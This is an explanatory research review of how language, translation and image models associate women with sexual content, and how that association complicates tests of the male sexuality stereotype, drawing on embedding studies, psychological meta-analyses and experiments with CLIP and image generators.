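# Sexualisation of women in language and image models, and how it affects measurements of male sexuality stereotypes

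## Two different stereotypes about gender and sex

Language models and machine translation systems learn from large collections of human writing, and their output tends to repeat common beliefs about men and women. One such belief, the male sexuality stereotype, is that men want, seek and think about sex more than women do. Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* with sentences such as "I like casual sex, no strings attached", which a stereotyped system should assign to a male speaker. Overall, the systems assigned these sentences to a female speaker more readily than sentences about any other trait stereotyped as male.

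A common guess at the reason is sexualisation, which means presenting a person mainly in terms of sexual appeal or use, including where the context gives no reason for it. Writers sexualise women so often, on this view, that the link between women and sex outweighs the belief about men. Whether the guess is a good one depends partly on what "sexual" means, because the word covers at least four beliefs:

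1. Men want sex more than women do.
2. Women are sexually desirable.
3. Women are there for other people to look at or use.
4. A woman who wants sex deserves a lower opinion than a man who wants it just as much.

A person can hold all four without contradiction, and many people do. But they are different claims, so a test of one doesn't measure the others.

### Desire and desirability

Desire, as the word is used here, is wanting sex: the person who has it is the one who acts or feels. Desirability is attracting the desire of others, which makes the person its target. Either can go to either gender:

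| | A man | A woman |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | He felt aroused. | She felt aroused. |
| Desirability | Everyone there wanted him. | Everyone there wanted her. |

A model could fully absorb both stereotypes, associating men with feeling desire and women with being desired. The male sexuality stereotype makes "He felt aroused" more typical than "She felt aroused". Sexualised writing about women contains many sentences like "Everyone there wanted her", which leave open what she wants.

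People conflate the two stereotypes partly because some theories link them. *Sex Drive* (Frankenbach, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes one of these, sexual economics theory, in which men's stronger drive makes them "buyers" who spend resources to obtain sex and women "sellers" who supply it. The theory thus treats men's desire and women's desirability as parts of the same transaction. The table only separates the roles, so unlike the theory, it does not depend on men having a stronger drive.

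Pikuliak and colleagues say that their test sentences for this stereotype cover topics including sex and desirability, but the five examples they print are all about desire. The speaker likes porn, "only wanted to hook up", or could not wait to get home before having sex. In one example, "I felt randomly aroused when I saw a sexy body", the speaker feels desire and someone else's body is desirable. A reader who believed that men desire and women are desired would picture a man speaking. The reader would picture a woman only by associating "sexy body" with women and ignoring whose body it is.

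### Objectification

The belief that women are there to be looked at or used has its own literature in philosophy and psychology. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's essay "Objectification" (1995) lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing: as a tool for one's own purposes, as lacking self-determination, as inert, as interchangeable with others, as something one may break or break into, as property, or as having no feelings worth considering. Nussbaum did not think all of these were always wrong. Lovers who respect each other may briefly treat one another as bodies without doing harm, but using someone merely as a tool is much harder to excuse.

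The psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts proposed objectification theory in 1997 to describe how objectification affects women. They argued that in a culture that treats women's bodies as things to look at, girls and women learn to see themselves as an observer would and habitually monitor their appearance. This monitoring brings shame and anxiety, interrupts concentration and makes them less aware of what is happening inside their bodies. Fredrickson and Roberts linked these effects to depression, eating disorders and sexual dysfunction.

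Neither account implies that women want more sex. If anything, they point towards less desire, since people who treat a woman as inert and without feelings don't credit her with desires, and a woman busy with how she looks may notice less of her own arousal. This is a problem for the simplest version of the guess about sexualisation. Cultural objectification of women would readily explain why a system puts a woman in the sentence "Everyone there wanted her", but it is a much weaker explanation for why a system would attribute "I like casual sex" to a woman, unless the system associates women with the subject of sex regardless of who is doing the wanting.

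Researchers have also measured acting and being looked at separately in text. *Reflecting the Male Gaze* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2024) does this for 79 popular novels, most of them from between 1840 and 1940. The first measure, agency bias, uses the share of mentions in which a character is the grammatical agent, the one who initiates the event (Alice in "Bob was seen by Alice"). It is the share for male characters divided by the share for female characters, minus one, so zero means no difference. The second measure, appearance bias, is how much closer a novel moves female words than male words to words about looks and clothing.

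Both averages were above zero, at 0.067 for agency and 0.176 for appearance, but the correlation between the two measures across the novels was only 0.104. Novelists who give women little agency therefore do not seem especially likely to dwell on their appearance.

Luo and colleagues also report that novels by men reliably show both biases and novels by women show neither. This contrast is less certain than it sounds, because the average appearance bias was slightly higher in the novels by women (0.185 against 0.164). However, there were only 23 novels by women, and a few extreme ones raised their average.

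### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists can test the belief that men want sex more than women do. Frankenbach and colleagues define sex drive as a person's average sexual motivation over time, counting only the desire for sex as an end in itself, not as a way to gain closeness or relieve stress. They measure it through sexual thoughts and fantasies, feelings of desire, and behaviour, mainly masturbation. Across 211 studies with 621,463 participants, they found a stronger sex drive in men (g = 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.81).

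The statistic g is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, a g of 0.69 means that a randomly picked man has a stronger sex drive than a randomly picked woman about 69% of the time, and that about a quarter of women score above the average man. HealthDay's *Gender differences spill into sex drive* (2022), a news report on the research, also reported that roughly a quarter of women want sex as much as their male peers.

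These figures are mostly self-reported, and men may exaggerate while women hold back. When Frankenbach and colleagues adjusted for biased answers, the gap shrank to 0.54, or about 65 pairs in 100. The choice of questions matters too. Among the earlier studies they review, a four-item scale gave a gap of 1.20, while a two-question survey of more than 200,000 people in 53 nations gave 0.62. A separate study, *Does Sexual Desire Fluctuate More Among Women than Men?*, followed people for 13 years and collected 5,562 ratings of desire. Men averaged 5.93 and women 4.94, a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. Women's ratings also varied more around their own averages.

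Researchers also disagree about why the gap exists. The psychologists Conley and Yang criticised how Frankenbach's team had interpreted its findings, and the team replied in *Gender differences in sex drive* (2024). The team conceded that women's sexual experiences are generally more negative than men's, and that this could explain part of the gap. It also accepted that social surroundings may well affect the sex drives of both women and men, and that research often portrays the differences as larger than they probably are. It denied having argued that biology determines the differences.

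The average difference is real, though its origin is disputed. The belief about men is separate from that difference, and it is wrong about a great many women and men when held as a rule about individuals. Frankenbach and colleagues suggest how the difference could contribute to the belief. If a difference is large enough for people to notice in daily life, a society is likely to build it into its gender roles, and the roles may then enlarge it.

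For anyone testing a model, the important point is that the fact and the belief agree in direction. A system that tracked the surveys would lean masculine on sentences about wanting sex, and so would a system that had learned the stereotype. A masculine score could not tell these apart. A feminine score fits neither, which is why it needs some other explanation. (One should not push this too far, because training text is not a survey, and the people who write about their desires are not a random sample of the people who have them.)

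Sex drive is also different from what the sentence about casual sex describes. Measures of sexual thoughts, desire and masturbation do not include a taste for sex without commitment. A 2001 review by Baumeister and colleagues did include the number of partners people want and their attitudes to sex, and it found stronger motivation in men on every indicator. Frankenbach and colleagues point out, though, that not all of those indicators are equally good measures of drive.

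Casual sex matters more for the remaining belief, that people should think less of a woman who wants sex. Psychologists call this the sexual double standard. A meta-analysis by Endendijk, van Baar and Deković (2020) found that people expected frequent sexual activity more of men than of women and judged it more favourably in men, but the effect was small, at d = 0.25 (d, like g, measures a difference in standard deviations). The effect was larger when researchers asked what society expects and thinks than when they asked for respondents' own opinions.

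*Sexual (Double) Standards Revisited* (Weber and Friese, 2024) measured how this standard varies with the level of sexual activity. On a scale from −6 to 6, 342 participants in Germany rated how society would view 25-year-old men and women at seven levels, from none to a lot, of seven outcomes that included partners, masturbation and desire. On every outcome, men were rated more favourably than women at the highest levels and less favourably at the lowest. But both genders nearly always got their best ratings at low or moderate levels.

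The exception was casual partners, where ratings for women fell with each additional one. The level that participants thought society would like best came to about two casual partners in a lifetime for a man and fewer than one for a woman. For sexual desire, the best-rated levels were much closer, at about two occasions a day for a man and one and a half for a woman. The double standard therefore applies more strongly to a sentence like "I like casual sex" than to one about desire alone.

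*Examining the Sexual Double Standards and Hypocrisy in Partner Suitability Appraisals* (Kennair, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) found no traditional double standard for promiscuous behaviour when 923 participants in Norway were asked how a prospective partner's sexual history would affect their own willingness to have sex or start a relationship. This result may depend on the country, but it may also depend on the question, since Weber and Friese also found weaker and less consistent differences when they asked for personal judgements. Most people may believe that a double standard exists while fewer of them apply it themselves.

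Marks and Padgett (2024), in *The Sexual Double Standard toward Non-Heterosexual Populations*, found only a weak double standard in how people judge gay men and lesbian women, and possibly a reversed one. Participants rated highly sexually active gay men as the least moral, and more masculine participants liked highly sexually active lesbian women best. That preference may reflect the women's desirability as much as tolerance of women's desire.

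The double standard could lead a language model to associate women with casual sex. Somebody who condemns a woman for sleeping around still mentions women and casual sex in the same sentence, and a large amount of such writing would link the two, even though its message is that women should not behave that way.

### How each kind of system comes to produce a gender

A model encodes words, sentences and images as lists of numbers, called representations, which it learns from its training data. The simplest kind is the word embedding, a list that stands for one word. Training gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts, so "doctor" ends up nearer to "nurse" than to "gravel". Researchers usually measure nearness by treating the lists as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

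Researchers can measure whether an embedding associates a subject with women or men by checking whether words about that subject lie nearer to "she", "woman" and "sister" or to "he", "man" and "brother". Luo and colleagues did this with about a thousand words for appearance, and the same procedure works for words about sex. But these embeddings give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, and "he wants her" and "she wants him" use nearly the same words. The comparison can therefore show that women and sex go together in the training text, but not whether women are described as desiring or being desired.

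Language models process whole sentences. Engineers train a masked language model by hiding words and having it predict them from the text on both sides. Researchers can therefore leave a gap in front of *said: "I am emotional"* and see how probable the model rates "He" and "She" as the missing word. Pikuliak and colleagues divide the probability of "He" by that of "She", so a larger number means a more masculine answer.

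A generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, predicts each piece of a text using only what comes before it, so the quotation has to come first. The researcher supplies *"I am emotional,"* and measures how probable "he said" and "she said" are as the next words.

Translation systems can be tested without a gap to fill, because some languages mark the speaker's gender in their grammar. "I am emotional" becomes *Som emotívny* in Slovak if a man is speaking and *Som emotívna* if a woman is. The system has to choose one, and researchers count the masculine and feminine endings. Which sentences force the choice depends on the language. The "I like" in "I like casual sex" reveals the speaker's gender in Slovak, where a man says *mám rád* and a woman says *mám rada*, but not in Russian, where both say *я люблю*.

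In each of these tests, the model has to produce a gendered word, and the training data make one option more likely. The researcher does not ask for an opinion about men or women.

Nearly all of this work uses only two genders. Pikuliak and colleagues explain that they rely on grammatical gender, and that languages often have no established forms for non-binary speakers. Luo and colleagues note that most measures of gender bias, including theirs, compare exactly two groups. Weber and Friese asked only about men and women because the double standard includes no expectations about anyone else.

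Counting only masculine and feminine wording also affects the results. Pikuliak and colleagues leave out gender-neutral translations, which is one reason why an average of 3,016 of their 3,565 sentences remained for each pairing of system and language. In the English tests, the ratio compares only the masculine and feminine words, so a model that put most of its probability on "they" would still receive a score somewhere between masculine and feminine.

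## How text and word embeddings link women with sexual content

If sexualised writing causes the feminine scores, the text that models learn from should link women with sex. Researchers can check this with word embeddings or by counting how often sexual words occur in writing about each gender. Both methods can reveal a topic association, which is a link between a gender and a subject, regardless of who does what in the sentence.

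### How to score a word

In the simplest embedding test, which *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) describes, a word counts as female if its vector is closer to "she" than to "he". A single pair of words can behave oddly, though, so researchers now usually average over several. The Single-Category Word Embedding Association Test (SC-WEAT) uses at least eight words for each gender. To score a target word, a researcher follows these steps:

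1. Compute the cosine similarity between the target word and each of the gender words.
2. Average the similarities to the female words, and separately the similarities to the male words.
3. Subtract the male average from the female average.
4. Divide the difference by the standard deviation of all the similarities together.

The result is an effect size, d. The word leans female if d is positive and male if d is negative. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The accompanying p-value estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

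*Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* gives examples of cosine similarities from one set of embeddings. "Scientist" has a similarity of 0.767 to "researcher", 0.204 to "smart" and 0.036 to "instead".

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two to make the arithmetic easy to follow. It has only four gender words, and its vectors are invented, with "lingerie" at (4, 3) and "she" at (3, 4). Every vector has length 5, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by 25. For "lingerie" and "she", that is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96.

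| Gender word | Invented vector | Cosine with "lingerie" |
|---|---|---|
| she | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| woman | (5, 0) | 0.80 |
| he | (4, −3) | 0.28 |
| man | (3, −4) | 0.00 |

The female cosines average 0.88 and the male cosines 0.14, a difference of 0.74. The standard deviation of all four cosines is 0.447, so d = 0.74 / 0.447 = 1.66, a large female association.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes d easy to misread. It measures how cleanly the target separates the female words from the male words, but it is a poor measure of how close the target is to either group. A word with a cosine of 0.11 to each of eight female words and 0.10 to each of eight male words would have a d of about 1.94, the highest possible value, although the word has almost nothing to do with gender. In *ML-EAT*, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) also consider the usual association scores ambiguous and propose reporting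 the separate associations behind each score alongside it.

### Sexual words in GloVe

*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) is the study that Pikuliak and colleagues cite on the sexualisation of women. It applies SC-WEAT to two widely used sets of English embeddings, GloVe and fastText. Both were trained on text from Common Crawl, a scrape of the public web. GloVe used 840 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) from 2014 and covers 2.2 million words, while fastText used 600 billion from 2017 and covers 2 million. The female words were *female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter* and *sister*, and the male words were *male, he, him, his, man, boy, son* and *brother*.

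Of the 1,000 most frequent words in each embedding, 774 leaned male in GloVe and 651 in fastText. To find out which subjects went with each gender, the researchers took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words that leaned female with an effect size (d) of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05, and did the same for words that leaned male. They then sorted each list into 11 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors lying close together, and named the clusters by reading them. They did not choose any subjects in advance, so the method did not favour sexual content over other subjects.

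Two of the 11 female clusters were sexual, and the researchers labelled them "Obscene Adult Material" and "Sexual Profanities". None of the 11 male clusters was sexual. The other female clusters included beauty, fashion, cooking, health and women's names, while the male ones included sport, engineering, big technology companies, religion and war.

Caliskan and colleagues give no percentage, but their appendix lists every word. The two sexual clusters hold 67 and 40 words, or 107 of the 1,000. One cluster is in lower case and the other is almost entirely capitalised, so many words appear twice, and ignoring capitals leaves 81 distinct words. They include names for body parts and slurs such as "slut" and "whore". About a tenth of the list is therefore sexual, but this is a rough estimate because the clusters also contain "galleries", "Her" and "00".

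"Girl", "teen", "Mom" and "webcam" have ordinary meanings, and Caliskan and colleagues argue that they were grouped with sexual words because of the contexts in which people use them. Some of those contexts may be pornography sites. "Pics", "Amateur", "galleries" and "xxx" look like menu items from such a site, and the researchers note that capitalised words are more common in the titles and headers of web pages. The clusters probably reflect sites that label their pictures by the women in them more than the way people ordinarily write about women.

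The word "horny" appears in both clusters. It describes wanting sex, so under the male sexuality stereotype it should lean male. But pornographic titles often apply it to women, presenting them as eager in order to appeal to the viewer. If that is how the word came to lean female, a model could learn to associate women with *wanting* sex from text that treats them as objects. Objectification would then be a more plausible explanation for a feminine score on "I like casual sex" than it first appears. However, one word is weak evidence, and the embedding does not preserve the sentences in which the word appeared.

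Readers could mistake two other results in the study for evidence about sexual desire. Words associated with men had slightly higher ratings for "arousal", but arousal in those ratings means being active or excited in general, and the correlation was only about 0.12. The researchers also expected men to be more associated with verbs if text presents them as active. Among the 10,000 most frequent words associated with each gender, fastText had more verbs on the male side (613 against 482), but GloVe had more on the female side (769 against 594).

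The link with sex differs between groups of women. "Asian" appears in the capitalised sexual cluster, and no other ethnic group is named so directly. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) used an algorithm to group personal names and find the words most associated with each group. For one group of names in GloVe, these words included "pornstar", "hottie" and "nubile". For another group, in fastText, they included "maid" and "busty".

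### Why rare words can look female

Most sexual words are much rarer than "time" or "people", and in GloVe rarity alone can make a word look female. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) averaged the gender scores of words at different levels of frequency, using the same sixteen gender words as Caliskan's team. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, the 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned male on average, and the rarer words leaned female.

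Common words might lean male in embeddings because they really occur more often around men. To test this, the researchers shuffled the words of the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion tokens, and trained new embeddings on the result, repeating the process with five different shuffles. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but makes its neighbours random, so a sound measure should find no gender pattern. Yet frequent words still leaned male, and in GloVe rare words still leaned female.

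This is probably because a word's vector encodes its frequency as well as its meaning. GloVe tends to place words of similar frequency close together. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times, so common words tend to be closer to "he" and rare words closer to "she".

A companion paper by Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tests this by deleting sentences that contain "he". When about 10,000 uses of "he" remained, against more than 3 million of "she", "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess" in GloVe, and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". The fastText scores also shifted, until every word leaned female.

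So how much of the sexual clustering could be an artefact? The counts that Caliskan and colleagues published allow a partial check. Subtracting the totals for the more frequent words gives the share of words that lean female in each band of frequency:

| Frequency rank | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 23% | 35% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 36% | 43% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 46% | 44% |

In GloVe, the share of words that lean female rises as words get rarer, as Valentini's team would predict. But even in the rarest band that share is slightly below half, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain why so many sexual words lean female.

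The artefact is a bigger problem for the comparison between women and men. Among the 10,000 most frequent GloVe words, 2,686 lean male with a d above 0.5 and only 1,229 lean female. The researchers therefore had to include rarer words to collect 1,000 female words than to collect 1,000 male ones. A male-leaning sexual word could have been as common as some words on the female list but too rare for the male list. The absence of a sexual cluster among the male words is therefore weaker evidence than the presence of two among the female words.

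The comparison would be fairer if both lists stopped at the same rank, or if each sexual word were scored against ordinary words of the same frequency. Caliskan and colleagues report clusters only for GloVe. Repeating the clustering on fastText would also help, because the female share in fastText barely changes after the first 1,000 words.

### A measure based on co-occurrence

Valentini and colleagues prefer a measure that uses no vectors. It comes from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance. Taking the PMI of a word with the female words and subtracting its PMI with the male words leaves a simple ratio:

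score = log [ P(word | near female words) / P(word | near male words) ]

The experiments count a word as "near" another if it is within ten words of it. Suppose a text has 1 million words near female words, 60 of which are "naked", and 3 million words near male words, 90 of which are "naked". The raw count is higher for men only because the text mentions men more. The rates are 60 and 30 per million, so "naked" is twice as likely near female words, and the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

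The PMI score showed no clear dependence on word frequency in either the original or the shuffled Wikipedia. It was slightly male at every frequency, so a strongly female score for sexual words would run opposite to this bias. However, counts for rare words are noisy, and the score ignores indirect connections. If one slang term often appears near "she" and its synonym never does, embeddings may still place the synonym close to "she", but PMI does not. Researchers using PMI would need a long list of sexual words.

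The obvious next step is to compute this score on Common Crawl for the words in Caliskan's sexual clusters, since Valentini and colleagues used Wikipedia and did not examine sexual vocabulary separately.

### Counting sexual words directly

The closest existing substitute is a count of words in Wikipedia biographies. In *First Women, Second Sex*, Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015) studied 893,380 English biographies, 15.5% of them about women. They took word lists from a standard psychological dictionary, removed false matches (the pattern for "virgin" also caught "Virginia"), and calculated the share of women's and men's biographies that used each word in the introduction. Because they compared shares within each gender, the much larger number of men's biographies did not skew the result.

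Of the 105 words in the dictionary's sexual category, 85% were relatively more frequent in introductions about women. The only other category of the 20 that differed significantly was words about thinking, which were more frequent for men. The sexual category also passed the stricter 1% level, which matters because with 20 tests, one result at the usual 5% level could easily be due to chance.

The frequency artefact cannot explain this result, because it does not rely on embeddings. But the difference was small in absolute terms. The typical word in the category appeared in about one in 10,000 introductions about women and in even fewer about men. The most common by far was "love", which is not always sexual and appeared in 1.9% of women's introductions and 0.8% of men's. Women make up a quarter of the artists in the data but only 9% of the athletes, so some uses of "love" may come from the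 titles of songs and films. "Lesbian", also among the most common words for women, often describes the subject's own orientation.

Graells-Garrido and colleagues also measured whether a word, once used, kept recurring in the full article. For sexual words, they found no significant difference between women's and men's biographies. So sexual words are more common across women's biographies, but the writers do not seem to dwell on them more. The researchers still connect their results to Nussbaum's idea of denying someone's subjectivity, because men's introductions contain more words about thinking and women's contain more about sex. Word counts are weak evidence for this, since a biography of a sex researcher would also count as sexualised.

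The Wikipedia evidence therefore supports the direction of the GloVe result, but it is weak evidence of the size. Wikipedia is edited and contains almost no pornography, while Common Crawl covers a much wider range of the web. If most of the association comes from pornographic pages, it should be weak in Wikipedia and strong in a web scrape, and the evidence so far fits that.

The novels that Luo and colleagues analysed are less useful as a check, because their method measures agency and appearance but does not count sexual words, and the appearance score relies on GloVe. The method does subtract the score that the vectors had before training on the novel, which should remove some of the distortion. Their review of earlier research is more relevant. It covers studies of films, Wikipedia entries and fairy tales, which found that when female characters acted, they were more likely than male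 characters to initiate events related to family, appearance and sexuality, while male characters initiated more events related to work and violence. A topic association alone could not show that the women initiated these events.

Song lyrics are a different kind of text because many are in the first person. Betti, Abrate and Kaltenbrunner (2023), in *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics*, ran a classifier on 377,808 English songs from 1960 to 2009. It flagged sexist passages in 23.7% of the songs, including 30.0% of those by male solo artists and 19.6% of those by female solo artists. The figures were higher for songs in the American Billboard charts, at 43.4% for male solo artists and 29.8% for female solo artists.

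The classifier behind these figures detects stereotypes, rules about how women and men should behave, and support for inequality. It cannot separate out sexual content, so the figures do not measure sexualisation. In a test on 190 labelled songs, about a quarter of those it flagged as sexist were not.

Betti and colleagues summarise earlier studies that coded smaller samples of popular songs by hand. These studies found that references to sexual desire rose sharply after the 1990s, while references to love declined. They also found that male artists were more likely than female artists to objectify other people, especially women, while female artists were more likely to objectify themselves.

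That last finding is directly relevant to sentences such as "I like casual sex", because a woman who sings about herself as a sexual object supplies first-person text in which the speaker is female and the subject is sex. But the collection has more than twice as many songs by male solo artists as by female ones, and a man who sings about whom he wants supplies similar text with a male speaker. Training on lyrics could therefore lead a model to link sex more strongly with either gender. When Betti and colleagues trained embeddings on the lyrics, words about appearance had no significant association of their own with either gender, even in the songs by men.

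### Sexual content in text that models write

The most detailed figures on generated text come from models that are now several generations old. Wyer and Black (2025), in *Algorithmic bias*, collected 90,000 completions from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2021 and 2022. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix, so GPT-3 was trained partly on the same source as GloVe. The researchers used five openings, such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", and repeated them with "men" and "people". They generated 2,000 completions for each opening with each model version, then used software to sort the results into topics.

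The largest topic for women was sexualised violence, followed by abortion. Together they made up 24% of the completions in the 15 largest topics. For men, the two largest topics were God and superheroes, at 56%. One completion of "Why are women so" blamed women for how they react to rape.

By a rough measure, GPT-3 wrote about non-violent sex as often for men as for women. Such content made up 8% of the completions in the largest topics for women. For men, the penis and Viagra accounted for 7% and sexuality for another 3%. The completions for women stood out for sexual violence, in which women appear mainly as victims. A model with that pattern would strongly associate women with sexual subjects without having learned anything about women's desire.

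The topics are approximate, since the sorting software can group the same text differently when run again. Wyer and Black also used a classifier to score the text for toxic language. Scores for text about women rose over the three versions, while scores for text about men fell. The trend is surprising because OpenAI had introduced training on human feedback by the last version, partly to reduce harmful output. Some of the trend may be due to the classifier, which could score a passage as more toxic because it mentions rape, even if the passage is sympathetic.

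Comparable counts for newer models are scarce. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) tested several models with descriptions of marginalised groups and scored the completions for hurtful language. The completions often sexualised Black, African, African-American and Haitian women in the United States, as well as LGBTQIA+ people. They sexualised Arab and European women less often. The researchers suggest that sexualised completions raised the scores for some groups, but the score also covers other kinds of hurtful language, so it does not measure how much of the text was sexual. Tests that use only "he" and "she" can miss these differences between groups, because an average over all women can hide a much stronger association for some of them.

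Research on chatbots has mostly tested whether they will produce sexual text at all. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in April and May 2025. Its prompts included 20 explicit requests and 8 requests for information or ethical guidance. In one explicit request, the user asks the chatbot to play a girlfriend called Amy. Because the prompt specifies a woman, a sexual answer would not show whether the chatbot associates sex more with women. To test that, researchers would have to compare the answers with those to the same request for a boyfriend.

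## How image models sexualise women

The other study on sexualisation that Pikuliak and colleagues cite is about images. Image models learn from pictures on the web, so if those pictures sexualise women, the pictures the models generate probably will too.

A sexual picture is evidence that an image model sexualises women only if nobody asked for sexual content. A nude made on request shows what the user wanted and what the filters allow. But if a user asks for a photo of a woman holding a phone and the model shows her in her underwear, the model has added the sexual content. The generated pictures discussed here come from prompts (the text describing the picture) that did not ask for sexual content, or from no prompt at all.

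### Completing a cropped portrait

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted the word-association test to images. No single pixel represents "woman" as a word vector does, so they used a set of pictures for each idea and averaged a model's internal numbers over each picture to get its vector. For "male", they searched for words such as "man", "uncle" and "grandpa" and collected about five pictures for each word. The rest of the calculation is the same as for words.

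The study tested two image models, iGPT and SimCLRv2. iGPT learns to predict the next pixel, much as a language model predicts the next word, while SimCLRv2 learns to match altered copies of the same picture. Both were trained without labels on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web images, mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Both associated men with careers and women with family (d = 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2), but none of the association tests involved sexual content.

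Steed and Caliskan's evidence on sexualisation comes from a small additional experiment. They took ten computer-generated portraits, five of male-looking and five of female-looking people, cropped them below the neck, and had iGPT complete each one eight times. This gave 40 pictures for each gender. In 21 of the 40 pictures of women (52.5%), the woman wore a bikini or a low-cut top. Only 3 of the 40 men (7.5%) were shirtless or wore a low-cut top, while 17 wore suits or other work clothes.

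Steed and Caliskan call this a qualitative case study. The 80 pictures come from only ten faces, and completions of the same face probably resemble each other. Ten faces could still be enough to rule out luck. If every female face had a larger number of revealing completions than every male face, the chance that a random division into two groups of five would match that split is 1 in 252. The totals do not show whether the faces divided this way.

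Some of the gap may also come from what counted as revealing, since low-cut tops are ordinary clothing for women but unusual for men. The training pictures matter too. ImageNet, a dataset built for object recognition, has categories for bikinis and brassieres as well as suits and Windsor ties, so it may contain a higher proportion of swimwear pictures than a random sample of web photographs.

Unlike most later experiments, this one used no prompt, which is an advantage because only the face and neck could have led iGPT to produce a bikini.

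### Pictures with captions

Many newer models learn from images and text together. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine CLIP models in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*. CLIP models train on hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. Training moves each picture's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. A trained model can then score how well any phrase fits any picture, using the cosine between their vectors.

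People tend to attribute fewer emotions to a woman when they see her as a sexual object. Wolfe and colleagues looked for a similar effect in CLIP using photographs made for research on objectification. The photographs show ten white women from the waist up, each wearing a black shirt in some pictures and only a black bra in others. The women's expressions are posed to show anger, sadness, happiness or no emotion.

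The researchers compared how well phrases such as "angry person" and "person" fitted each picture. A positive d means that the phrases naming the emotion were relatively more associated with the women in shirts. These are the results for strongly expressed emotions:

| Emotion | Range of d across the nine models | Models with a significant positive d |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.26 to 1.37 | 7 |
| Sadness | −0.06 to 1.61 | 5 |
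| Happiness | −1.08 to 1.26 | 2 |

For happiness, one model also had a significant result in the opposite direction. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that photos of smiling people are so common online that happiness may be the default, and that "happy" may also describe the viewer's pleasure.

The effect also occurred in a captioning program built on CLIP, which wrote 1,000 captions for each photograph. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she wore only a bra. This may be because the image areas that most influenced CLIP's score covered, on average, only the face when she wore a shirt, but the face and chest when she wore a bra.

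A simpler explanation than objectification is that a bra is unusual in a portrait, so someone writing a caption would probably mention it before the woman's mood. A diving helmet might have the same effect on a model. To separate these explanations, researchers would need pictures of the same women in conspicuous but non-sexual clothing, and matching pictures of shirtless men. Wolfe and colleagues note that no comparable set of photographs of men exists, so the experiment cannot show that the effect is specific to women.

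Another of their tests does compare women with men. It used 20 pictures of women and 20 of men for each of three professions (scientists, doctors and chief executives), none of them sexually suggestive. They measured how closely each model matched the pictures to job titles and to phrases such as "person to kiss" and "person to have sex with". Pictures of women matched the sexual phrases, relative to the job titles, significantly more than pictures of men did in eight of the nine models for chief executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists.

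The score subtracts one association from another, so this result doesn't by itself show that CLIP associates women with sex. A model with no sexual association could produce the same result if it merely treated "chief executive officer" as a worse description of a woman. Reporting each association separately, as Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe later proposed, would resolve this ambiguity.

The pictures of professionals may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with gender. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, hid some of the objects in photographs or blurred the backgrounds, then measured gender bias again. Small changes, such as masking 10% of the objects, could shift the scores by up to 43% for CLIP models and 175% for models that answer questions about images. This is less of a problem for the photographs of shirts and bras, because the same women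 pose in both.

### What image generators add

Wolfe and colleagues also tested generators, which make new pictures from prompts. One of them, VQGAN-CLIP, adjusts a picture until CLIP scores it as a good match for the prompt. The researchers made 100 pictures from "an 18 year old girl" and 100 from "an 18 year old boy". Two of them independently judged whether each picture was sexualised, and they also ran detection software:

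| Judge | "Girl" | "Boy" |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |
| Software | 47% | 3% |

This comparison matters because detectors may flag women more readily than men. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) raises the same concern about the detector it used on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. It used the detector because the women in those pictures so often showed skin. In the VQGAN-CLIP test, the software flagged fewer pictures than either researcher did, for both genders, so it seems to have understated the gap. Many of the pictures of women literally objectified them by leaving out the head and showing only sexual body parts.

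An early version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produced sexualised pictures for 42% of "girl" prompts and at most 9% of "boy" prompts, according to the software. Stable Diffusion uses part of a CLIP model to process prompts. In the emotion test, that CLIP model showed no significant loss of anger or sadness when women wore only a bra. So a generator can sexualise women even when its CLIP model shows little effect in the emotion test.

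The wording of the prompt may have raised these rates. "Girl" was among the words in the sexual clusters that Caliskan and colleagues found, and "18 year old girl" could easily come from the title of a pornographic page, so a request for "a woman" might give a lower rate. But sexualisation also occurs without that phrase. Wolfe and colleagues point to the public anger at Lensa, a photo-editing app that sexualised women's pictures without their consent, but not men's.

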